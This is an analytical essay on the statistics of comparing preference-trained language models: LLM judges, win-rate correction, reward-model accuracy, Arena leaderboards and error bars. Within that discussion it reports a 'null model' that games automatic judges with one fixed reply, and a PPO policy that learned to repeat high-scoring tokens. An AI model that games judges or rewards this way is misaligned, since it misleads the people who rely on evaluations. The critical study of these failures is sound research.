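The choice of preference data also matters, and a larger dataset isn't always better. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on five public preference datasets with one DPO recipe. The model's average score over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 50.1 before training. Training on a selected mixture 30% smaller than the best dataset gave better results than that dataset on key benchmarks. In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. An efficient estimator can't improve the responses in a dataset, but wrong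 labels are the kind of problem that Xia and colleagues' correction addresses.

For training, the reply is mostly right. Kallus himself calls the contribution of his semiparametric method "primarily theoretical", and a developer with plenty of labels should probably spend the next month on data and settings. But a developer whose labels come from doctors or lawyers may not be able to triple the number of labels.

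The reply is weaker for evaluation, since tuning is itself a series of evaluations. Mahadik and colleagues found that the usual shortcut, picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, chose settings that were on average about halfway between the best and the worst. They used LLM judges instead. Two judges ranked the settings almost identically for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but their rankings were slightly negatively correlated for the smallest model. Even close agreement can't rule out a bias that both judges share. One set of human labels, reweighted for each version of the model, could correct a judge's scores for all versions, as long as no version's responses differed so much from the labeled ones that a few large weights determined the result.

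## Comparing trained models with judges, reward tests and leaderboards

Most researchers who propose an alignment method compare the finished models without corrected estimators. They train A and B on the same public preference data and report a win rate, usually from an LLM judge, on held-out prompts. Many also report how accurately a reward model ranks known pairs of answers, or a score on a public benchmark. Companies that release a chatbot often also enter it on a public leaderboard.

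*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued early on for using language models as judges, because human comparisons are expensive and open-ended questions have no reference answer for a program to check against. A judge can compare two answers or grade one answer on a scale. Comparing every pair becomes impractical with many models, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs. Grading avoids this problem, but grades can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. By November 2026, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers were also using judges' verdicts to train reward models and filter synthetic data. The same kind of model may therefore help to train a model and then grade it.

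### Win rates in a paper by statisticians

Statisticians follow this procedure too. Xu and colleagues, half of whom work in a statistics department, proved that their estimate of a win rate reaches the efficiency bound, and they drew 95% bands around its errors in simulations. But they didn't use the estimate or the bands to compare trained models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, once with their own method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), and once with each of seven variants of DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries. They reported DRPO's win rates, which ranged from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO, without intervals.

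The description of the evaluation doesn't give the number of judged pairs either. All seven rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 pairs per comparison. With that many, the margin of error on 57.5% would be about 7 points, so that result would be barely distinguishable from a tie.

The 98.5% is far outside any margin of error, but it is odd because, as Xu and colleagues point out, IPO and DRPO maximize the same objective when data are unlimited. They attribute the weak results of DPO and its variants to a reference policy that doesn't match the data. Poor tuning may also have contributed, since they ran all but one of the variants with default settings, which may not have suited IPO.

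The judge's instructions also affect what a win means. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to prefer the summary that drops unnecessary details and keeps the writer's main concern, and to prefer the shorter one if it is still clear. They added the length rule because GPT models tend to favor long answers. Neither rule covers accuracy. In one of their published examples, a student recalls spending two weeks looking for a freshman about four years earlier. Both summaries get the length of the search wrong, with DPO's giving it as four years and DRPO's as four weeks. The judge chose DRPO's summary, which is probably the better of the two, and described it as clear and concise.

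### How judge errors change a win rate

Suppose a judge agrees with people at rate $a$, whichever model they prefer. If people prefer A in a share $W$ of comparisons, the judge's win rate for A is

$$W_{\mathrm{judge}}=aW+(1-a)(1-W)$$

With $a=0.8$, a true win rate of 53% appears as 51.8%. Every lead shrinks to $2a-1$, or 60%, of its true size, so a tester needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect it. But if people prefer A, its apparent win rate is still above 50%.

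That changes if the judge makes more errors in one direction. Let $s$ be the chance that it sides with A when people prefer A, and $t$ the chance that it sides with B when people prefer B. Then

$$W_{\mathrm{judge}}=sW+(1-t)(1-W)$$

Suppose people prefer A in 47% of pairs. The judge picks A in 85% of the pairs where people prefer A ($s=0.85$) and picks B in 75% of the pairs where people prefer B ($t=0.75$). It then agrees with people on about 80% of pairs but gives A a win rate of 53.2%. Collecting more comparisons would narrow the confidence interval around 53.2% without correcting the error.

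*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on a share $r$ of cases can misstate a model's score by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. At that rate, the two scores would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points. The best models often differ by only a few points, and ranking them reliably would require an agreement rate above 99%.

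We can apply the first of these bounds to DRPO's results. Nobody has measured how often GPT-4o-mini agrees with people about these summaries, so the last column is based on an assumed agreement rate of 80%.

| DRPO against | Judge's win rate | Lowest possible win rate among people |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 43.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 49.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 52.5% |
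| CPO | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.5% |

In the worst case, people would prefer DRPO's summaries to those of only three of the seven variants. That would require every error to favor DRPO, which is unlikely unless the two methods differ in something that the judge overvalues, such as brevity. The judge probably also agrees with people more often when one summary is obviously bad, so its errors matter most for the close results at the top of the table.

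If a tester knows $s$ and $t$, the formula can be solved for $W$:

$$W=\frac{W_{\mathrm{judge}}-(1-t)}{s+t-1}$$

In the example above, this correction turns 53.2% back into 47%. A tester who wrongly assumed that both rates were 80% would get 55%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected number. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. It notes that most testers either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as combining several prompts.

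A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. A model that gets all of those right and also corrects some of the judge's mistakes loses a mark for each correction. If its true accuracy is 90%, it scores 94%, while a perfect model scores only 84%. Dorner and colleagues also tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by grading the ten best models against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right 79% of the time. The ranking changed a great deal, though it didn't fully reverse.

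### Length, order and self-preference

A judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first is easy to deal with, because shuffling the order turns it into noise that affects both models equally. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of pairs and agrees with people in the rest, and people prefer A 47% of the time. A's win rate is 57.6% if its answer always comes first, and 47.6% if the order is random, as it was in Xu and colleagues' tests.

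Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't correct for judges' preference for long answers or for text like their own, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position. Judges also tend to favor answers with lists, regardless of quality. If training makes A wordier than B, the preference for length favors A on every prompt. In their second task, a chatbot dialogue, Xu and colleagues used a common template to ask the judge only which response was more helpful. DRPO won all four of the examples they printed. In three of them, its response was clearly longer, and the judge praised it as more detailed or more comprehensive. Four selected examples can't establish a bias, and the extra detail may have been more helpful, but a win rate can't show whether the judge favored the responses for their length or their helpfulness.

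AlpacaEval, one of the best-known automatic benchmarks, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which also acts as the judge. It reports the ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the rate would be if both responses were equally long. When Xu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval on models trained for dialogue, the length adjustment changed most win rates by less than 3 points but raised one from 53.9% to 75.9%. AlpacaEval's developers warn that the adjusted rate may still favor models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs.

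The *AlpacaEval* README on ecosyste.ms reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, for a test that takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. That is impressive for telling strong models from weak ones, but it is little evidence that the test ranks similar models correctly. If every model in a correct ranking of 50 swapped places with a neighbor, the rank correlation with the original order would still be 0.998.

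The correlation also comes from models that nobody had built to fool the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question. People would not prefer this reply, because it has nothing to do with the question. The table compares the null model's scores with the best verified ones from before October 2024.

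| Benchmark | Questions | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, scale of 1 to 10 | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On AlpacaEval, the null model's win rate was 76.9% before adjusting for length. The adjustment, meant to prevent one kind of gaming, added almost 10 points because the reply was short. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so a model is unlikely to reach such scores by accident. This trick may also fail against newer judges. But training a model against a judge's verdicts selects for whatever the judge rewards, and the experiment shows that this can be far from a good answer.

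AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, a GPT-4 preview from 2023, limits its use in 2026. Current frontier models are several generations ahead of it and should beat it on most prompts. Small research models have the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues' models all did so badly against GPT-4 that the researchers replaced the baseline with their own model from before preference training. This separated the methods better, but the resulting scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

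### How much a judge can add to human labels

The safest way to use a judge is to check it against people on some of the pairs and subtract its average error, as in the earlier example of the judge that favored long responses. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the judge disagrees with people too often, the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the human labels alone. A tester can avoid this by averaging the two estimates and giving the corrected one less weight when the judge is poor. With the best weight, the average never has more variance than the human-only estimate.

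Dorner and colleagues asked how much they can reduce it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many verdicts the judge supplies, $n$ human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. They prove that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the verdicts and ignores the content of the prompts. For two models that win about equally often, and a judge that errs equally in both directions, $\rho=2a-1$.

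| Judge's agreement with people | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |

A tester who switches to a better judge may not move much further down this table, because people also disagree with one another. If four out of five people prefer the same answer in a typical pair, a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person only 80% of the time.

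Their best-known result concerns newly released models. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the tested model succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. This condition fits a test with right and wrong answers in which the new model is at least as good as the judge. In a close contest between A and B, the win rate is near 50% and even a mediocre judge agrees with people more often than that, so the limit doesn't apply and the gain, given by the table, can be above or below two. The gain can also exceed two when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could multiply the effective number of labels by up to four.

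In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible gain nearly always stayed below two, and on MMLU it was often much smaller. It exceeded two on MMLU when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also rose slightly above two for Llama-3 70B when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Most papers on alignment methods train small models and use a much stronger judge, so they may also see these larger gains when the questions have right answers. The judge's greater ability helps less when the question is which answer people prefer.

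A judge with a high agreement rate won't necessarily let researchers use fewer human labels. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of dangerous prompts, and a judge flags 5% of responses at random. Its verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time, and its overall estimate of 95% is right. But its flags carry no information about which responses are unsafe, so it can't reduce the number of human labels needed. This is a serious problem for alignment tests, which often look for rare failures.

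### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the trained model

Researchers who use a separate reward model often test it before training a policy with it. They usually measure accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the known better response a higher score. RewardBench, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, measures this on a fixed public set of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. A harder version followed in 2025, with four responses instead of two for most questions, so random guessing is right 25% of the time on those questions instead of 50%.

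A reward model's accuracy can't fully predict how the trained policy will behave. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, so doubling every score $r$ changes the policy exactly as halving $\tau$ would. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the responses doesn't change. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

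The other reason is that training favors responses the reward model mistakenly scores highly, even if they are rare. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. In a test set of responses from the reference policy, only about one pair in 5,000 would include the bad response, so the error would hardly affect accuracy. With $\tau=1$, the best policy under this reward model would multiply the bad response's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, and would give that response 69% of the time.

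Xu and colleagues ran into both problems when they trained a dialogue model with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They saved the reward model after one, two and three passes through the data. When the reward model overfitted or became too confident, the penalty stopped working and the policy learned to repeat high-scoring tokens. They kept the version from the first pass, which was 72.1% accurate. They report no accuracy for the other two, so their results don't show whether the accuracy test would have detected the problems.

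*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models can produce better language models than highly accurate ones. Mahadik and colleagues saw something similar with DPO, where the policy itself serves as the reward model, when they used the loss on held-out comparisons to choose settings. Very low accuracy is still a good reason to reject a reward model. But a gain of two points on RewardBench is weak evidence that a policy trained with that reward model will be better, so the policy has to be tested too.

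### Human votes on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, replaces the LLM judge with the public. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them or declare a tie. The organizers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to adjust each model's score for the strength of its opponents. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time. The site remains influential. *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT, 2026) describes companies that rely on such rankings to choose among hundreds of models.

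Arena collects votes from people who ask their own questions, which no fixed benchmark can do. But it compares whole products. If the developer of product A also used a larger model and better data than the developer of product B, a higher rank for A doesn't show that its alignment method is better.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also criticized the ranking itself in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under rules it had published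 in March 2024. It also calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises a score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

Rough arithmetic supports the organizers on the size of this effect. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical versions would then score about 14 points too high on average, equivalent to a 52% win rate for a model that is really no better. The effect is larger with fewer votes. One score that LMArena cites had a margin of error of 27 points, and at that margin the best of 27 identical versions would look more than 25 points better than it is. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the organizers planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

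New votes correct for luck, but not for a version's particular appeal to Arena's voters. If one of the 27 versions is chattier and voters like that, its lead on Arena is real and will last, even if the version is no more useful elsewhere. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit of the site, which is fair if the goal is to estimate what its voters prefer. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model has more reason for caution, since people tend to like agreeable answers.

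Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's scores. Increasing its share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on Arena itself would rise. The objection is correct, but the result is still a problem for anyone who uses ArenaHard to compare methods, because a model can more than double its score by training on similar prompts.

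The two sides disagreed less than it seemed about who receives this data. LMArena rejected a figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only models whose developers publish everything. Singh and colleagues list models with only their weights published as a separate group, at 29.7%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%. They also found that the organizers had withdrawn 205 of the 243 models without notice, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. This affects the scores because the Bradley-Terry method compares models that were never paired directly through the opponents they share. A retired model is not tested against new opponents or on new kinds of prompts, so its old score becomes less and less comparable with the rest. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

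### How a few votes can change first place

Even without gaming, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to find the votes that most affect a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they report that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes can change which model ranks first. According to The Decoder's article *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked far below it, one 43rd and the other 45th.

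Upsets matter so much because of how the Bradley-Terry model is fitted. Each vote pushes a model's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. That difference is 0.5 for a loss in an even contest and 0.95 for a loss in a contest the model had a 95% chance of winning. One careless vote for a weak opponent can therefore lower a leading model's score almost as much as two losses in even contests. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* extends this kind of check to votes that somebody adds or reverses, which is closer to what a cheater would do.

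Huang and colleagues' method looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result therefore means the top two models were practically tied, and it doesn't cast doubt on the gap between first place and 43rd. Two alignment methods applied to the same starting model are much more likely to rank close together, and then their order on a leaderboard is very weak evidence that one is better.

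## Saying how uncertain the comparison is

Xu and colleagues reported that DRPO beat ORPO in 57.5% of comparisons. Another team that repeated the experiment from scratch would get a somewhat different number. An error bar estimates how much the number would vary, but it includes only the sources of variation that the calculation treats as random.

| What could differ | How to average it out | Does a typical error bar cover it? |
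|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Use more prompts | Yes |
| Sampled responses | Draw several responses per prompt | Yes, mixed in with the prompts |
| Raters or judge | Use more raters or judges | Only their chance errors |
| Training runs | Train again with other random seeds | No |
| Base model | Repeat on other starting models | No |

A typical error bar comes from the spread of verdicts across prompts. Each prompt has its own responses and verdict, so the spread includes luck in sampling and chance errors in judging. A judge's consistent bias towards long answers moves every verdict the same way, so it doesn't show up in the spread. The spread also leaves out luck in training, because all of method A's responses come from one trained model. The error bar is therefore about right for the claim that this model beats that one, but too narrow for the claim that method A beats method B.

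### How many prompts a win rate needs

For $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate $\widehat W$ and its 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\widehat W(1-\widehat W)}{n}},\qquad \widehat W\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

With 200 prompts, a win rate of 57.5% has a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from 50.6% to 64.4%. With 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from 54.4% to 60.6%.

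According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI labs commonly publish charts with error bars that extend one standard error in each direction, and readers take bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. If two such bars just touch, and the models answered separate sets of questions, the gap between the models' scores is only 1.4 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large 16% of the time.

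Before running a test, researchers can work out how many prompts they need. To have an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a lead of $\delta$ over 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{\delta^2}$$

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

When a test is too small, its significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference between the methods. Suppose A's true win rate is 52% and researchers use 200 prompts. They will get a significant result only about 9% of the time, and about one in 15 of those results will favor B. When the result favors A, the observed win rate must be at least 57% to be significant, so the published lead over 50% will be at least three and a half times the true lead.

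### Pairs, clusters and repeated answers

Much of the current advice on error bars for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of questions. This assumption is rarely true, since few benchmark builders sample at random, but it lets researchers use the standard tools of experimental statistics.

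One of these tools is pairing. Suppose A gives a sycophantic answer to 200 of 1,000 prompts and B to 230 of the same prompts. If we treat the two rates as separate surveys, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 3.6 points and could be zero. But suppose 150 of the prompts caught both models, 50 caught only A and 80 caught only B. The prompts on which the models behaved alike tell us nothing about the difference. Taking the difference prompt by prompt cuts the margin to 2.2 points, and the interval now excludes zero. In general,

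$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores, about 0.62 here. A win rate needs no such adjustment, because each comparison already pits two answers to the same prompt against each other.

Miller's illustration compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 in multilingual arithmetic, while Galleon leads by 2.5 in mathematics. Only Galleon's lead is significant, and Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is better. That goes a little too far, because the confidence intervals for the other two tests include leads of 6 or 7 points for Dreadnought, so the data don't settle which model is better overall.

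Pairing usually narrows an interval, but clustering usually widens it. Some tests ask many questions about one passage, or put one question in many languages, and a model that fails one of these will often fail the others. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ is the average, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

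When all clusters have $m$ questions and scores within a cluster have correlation $r$, the clustered standard error is roughly $\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$, where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error that treats the questions as independent. Suppose the 1,000 prompts behind a 57.5% win rate are 100 requests, each worded ten ways, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error grows by a factor of 2.3, and the 95% interval widens to between 50.3% and 64.7%. The 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 180 independent ones.

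Miller measured this on real tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Miller concluded that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a paper from November 2026, applies the same concern to using earlier results to plan a test.

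Researchers can also draw several answers to each question. For two models with $K$ answers each, Miller's sample-size formula is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' expected scores, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's scores vary when it answers the same question again. With $\omega^2=1/9$ and no sampling noise, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. With the same $\omega^2$, a sampling variance of 1/6 for each model and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers help little, because they don't reduce $\omega^2$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimated these components for many pairs of models and found that noise from sampling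 answers typically exceeds noise from the choice of questions, so it is often worthwhile to ask each question more than once.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, even though it appears to take less compute than other methods. In one of his true-or-false examples, doing so raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so researchers would be measuring a different policy.

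### Small tests and TASTE

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent scores follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialized tests have fewer than a few hundred questions, and that intervals based on the normal curve are usually far too narrow for tests that small. They recommend other methods, some of them Bayesian. The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, since Miller assumes a large number of questions.

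How much the choice of formula matters depends on the score. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 100 prompts. The normal formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model's true rate of dangerous answers is certainly zero. The Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one, runs from 0 to 3.7%. Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right to advise against the normal formula for tests that look for rare failures.

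For scores near the middle, the choice of formula matters less than whether the data points are independent. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, describes a benchmark that tests whether models can judge AI safety research. Ten safety researchers used a five-point scale to score proposals written by a language model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of these pairs.

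The normal interval for that result runs from about 50% to 70%, and the Wilson interval from about 49.6% to 69.2%. Baig and colleagues instead draw a 95% band around chance, and they describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other models as within the noise. The band's upper edge is 60.2%, and 55 correct pairs out of 92 would be 59.8%, the closest possible result to that edge. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would get at least 55 pairs right about half the time.

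Both calculations wrongly treat the 92 pairs as independent. The pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of these appear ten times each. Without the 40 pairs that contain those four, Fable 5's score barely changes, at 62%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's falls from 56% to 40%. The labels are clustered too, since two researchers supplied 65 of the 92. Miller's formula doesn't directly fit this design because each pair belongs to two proposals. When Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers, they accounted for some of the clustering by repeatedly resampling whole prompts (the research questions behind the proposals) and recalculating the result. Doing this for the models' scores would probably give wider intervals.

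Baig and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the small number of pairs and the pairs' limited independence among the paper's limitations, and they warn in their summary that intervals of about 10 points either way make it hard to rank the models. The comparison between Fable 5 and other researchers holds up better. Those researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time, on 85 pairs, and the gap between that and Fable 5 has a rough interval of 4 to 31 points. But the 77% depends on how the benchmark's builders limited repeated proposals. When they removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%.

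The claim that Fable 5 improves with more reasoning shows why pairing matters. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, a net gain of about 11 of the 92 pairs. If only 15 verdicts changed, 13 for the better and 2 for the worse, that would be strong evidence. If 41 changed, 26 for the better and 15 for the worse, the gain could easily be luck. The published percentages fit both cases. The claim is more plausible because accuracy rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, when the model scored one proposal at a time, though that test used the same 92 pairs.

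### Testing a whole ranking

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, and some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a software library that takes a table with one row per question and returns intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. These methods are decades old, but Chandrahas argues that researchers have skipped them largely because they had to write the code themselves.

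As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, so he corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

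The three gaps that fail the correction may still be real. Each is 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors wide by the simple formula, so it would pass an ordinary test on its own. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he invented question-by-question results that matched them and used an unpaired test. He notes that this makes his count of failing gaps an upper bound. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in one of Miller's examples, a paired test would put these gaps at 3.1 to 3.4 standard errors, and all eight gaps in the ranking would pass the correction. The reanalysis gives more reason to publish question-by-question results than to distrust this ranking.

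### Uncertainty in the reward itself

Reward models produce a score without any indication of how well the data support it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each score an interval and allow some raters to be more reliable than others. In their model, a rater with known traits $u$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability

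$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x,u)=\sigma\big(s(u)\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)]\big)$$

If two responses differ by one point, a rater with $s=2$ chooses the better one 88% of the time, one with $s=1$ chooses it 73% of the time, and one with $s=0$ is guessing. A rater with a negative $s$ tends to choose the worse response. Doubling every $s$ and halving every reward would not change the predicted choices, so the researchers fix part of $s$ in advance. They then improve their estimates of the rewards and the raters' reliabilities in alternating steps.

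The model allows raters to differ in reliability but assumes they all share the same underlying reward, so it would treat a minority with opposite tastes as unreliable. This is a serious limitation when the disagreement is about values.

The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$ taken from a language model. The researchers prove that, with enough data, steps and a good starting point, the fitted weights have approximately normal errors. The interval for a reward is then

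$$\widehat r(x,y)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top\,\widehat V\,\phi(x,y)}{n}}$$

where $\widehat V$ describes the errors in the weights and includes the extra uncertainty from having to estimate $s$. In simulations with three features, 95% intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. The simulated data followed the model exactly, so this checks the mathematics and not the assumptions about people.

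For real data, Liu, Lu and Sun used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 2,048 features per response and details about 1,500 raters. Raters aged 55 to 64 had a reliability coefficient 0.283 above the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. That interval is suspiciously precise, because the formula treats all comparisons as independent even though each rater contributed about 28 on average and several can come from the same prompt. Miller's clustered standard errors address this problem.

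The researchers used the intervals to compare two older chat models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They counted a win only if the interval for the difference in reward excluded zero, and otherwise counted a tie as half a win. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, with six more wins than losses. In one tie, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. The intervals can't show whether the reward reflects what the user asked for. For example, Zephyr beat Dolly by 1.445 to −0.101 on a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, but its recipe used tequila, which makes a different drink, while Dolly's answer drifted into unrelated messages.

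These intervals for differences are probably too wide. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different models. But both rewards use the same fitted weights, so they share much of their error, and most of that cancels in the difference. The appropriate variance is

$$\frac{(\phi_1-\phi_0)^\top\,\widehat V\,(\phi_1-\phi_0)}{n}$$

If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding their variances makes the interval about three times too wide. This again comes from ignoring the pairing, and it may explain some of the ties.

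The intervals are also useful for choosing answers. Many systems generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest reward. Liu, Lu and Sun instead pick the answer with the highest lower bound, which avoids answers whose high score rests on little data. They tested four versions of this rule, each with five different numbers of candidates, and scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model. Answers picked by lower bound scored higher than those picked by reward in 17 of the 20 cases. For the basic version the gains were about 1 to 2%, and the researchers report no intervals for them.

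### What the NeurIPS checklist asks for

NeurIPS requires authors to say whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines reproduced in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), authors can answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should name the source of variation that the bars cover, such as the random seed or the split between training and test data, explain the calculation and its assumptions, and say whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if labeled. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces nearly the same text.

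These requests are sensible, but an author can meet them with an error bar that covers only variation across prompts, as long as the paper says so. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a difference between methods would still appear after retraining.

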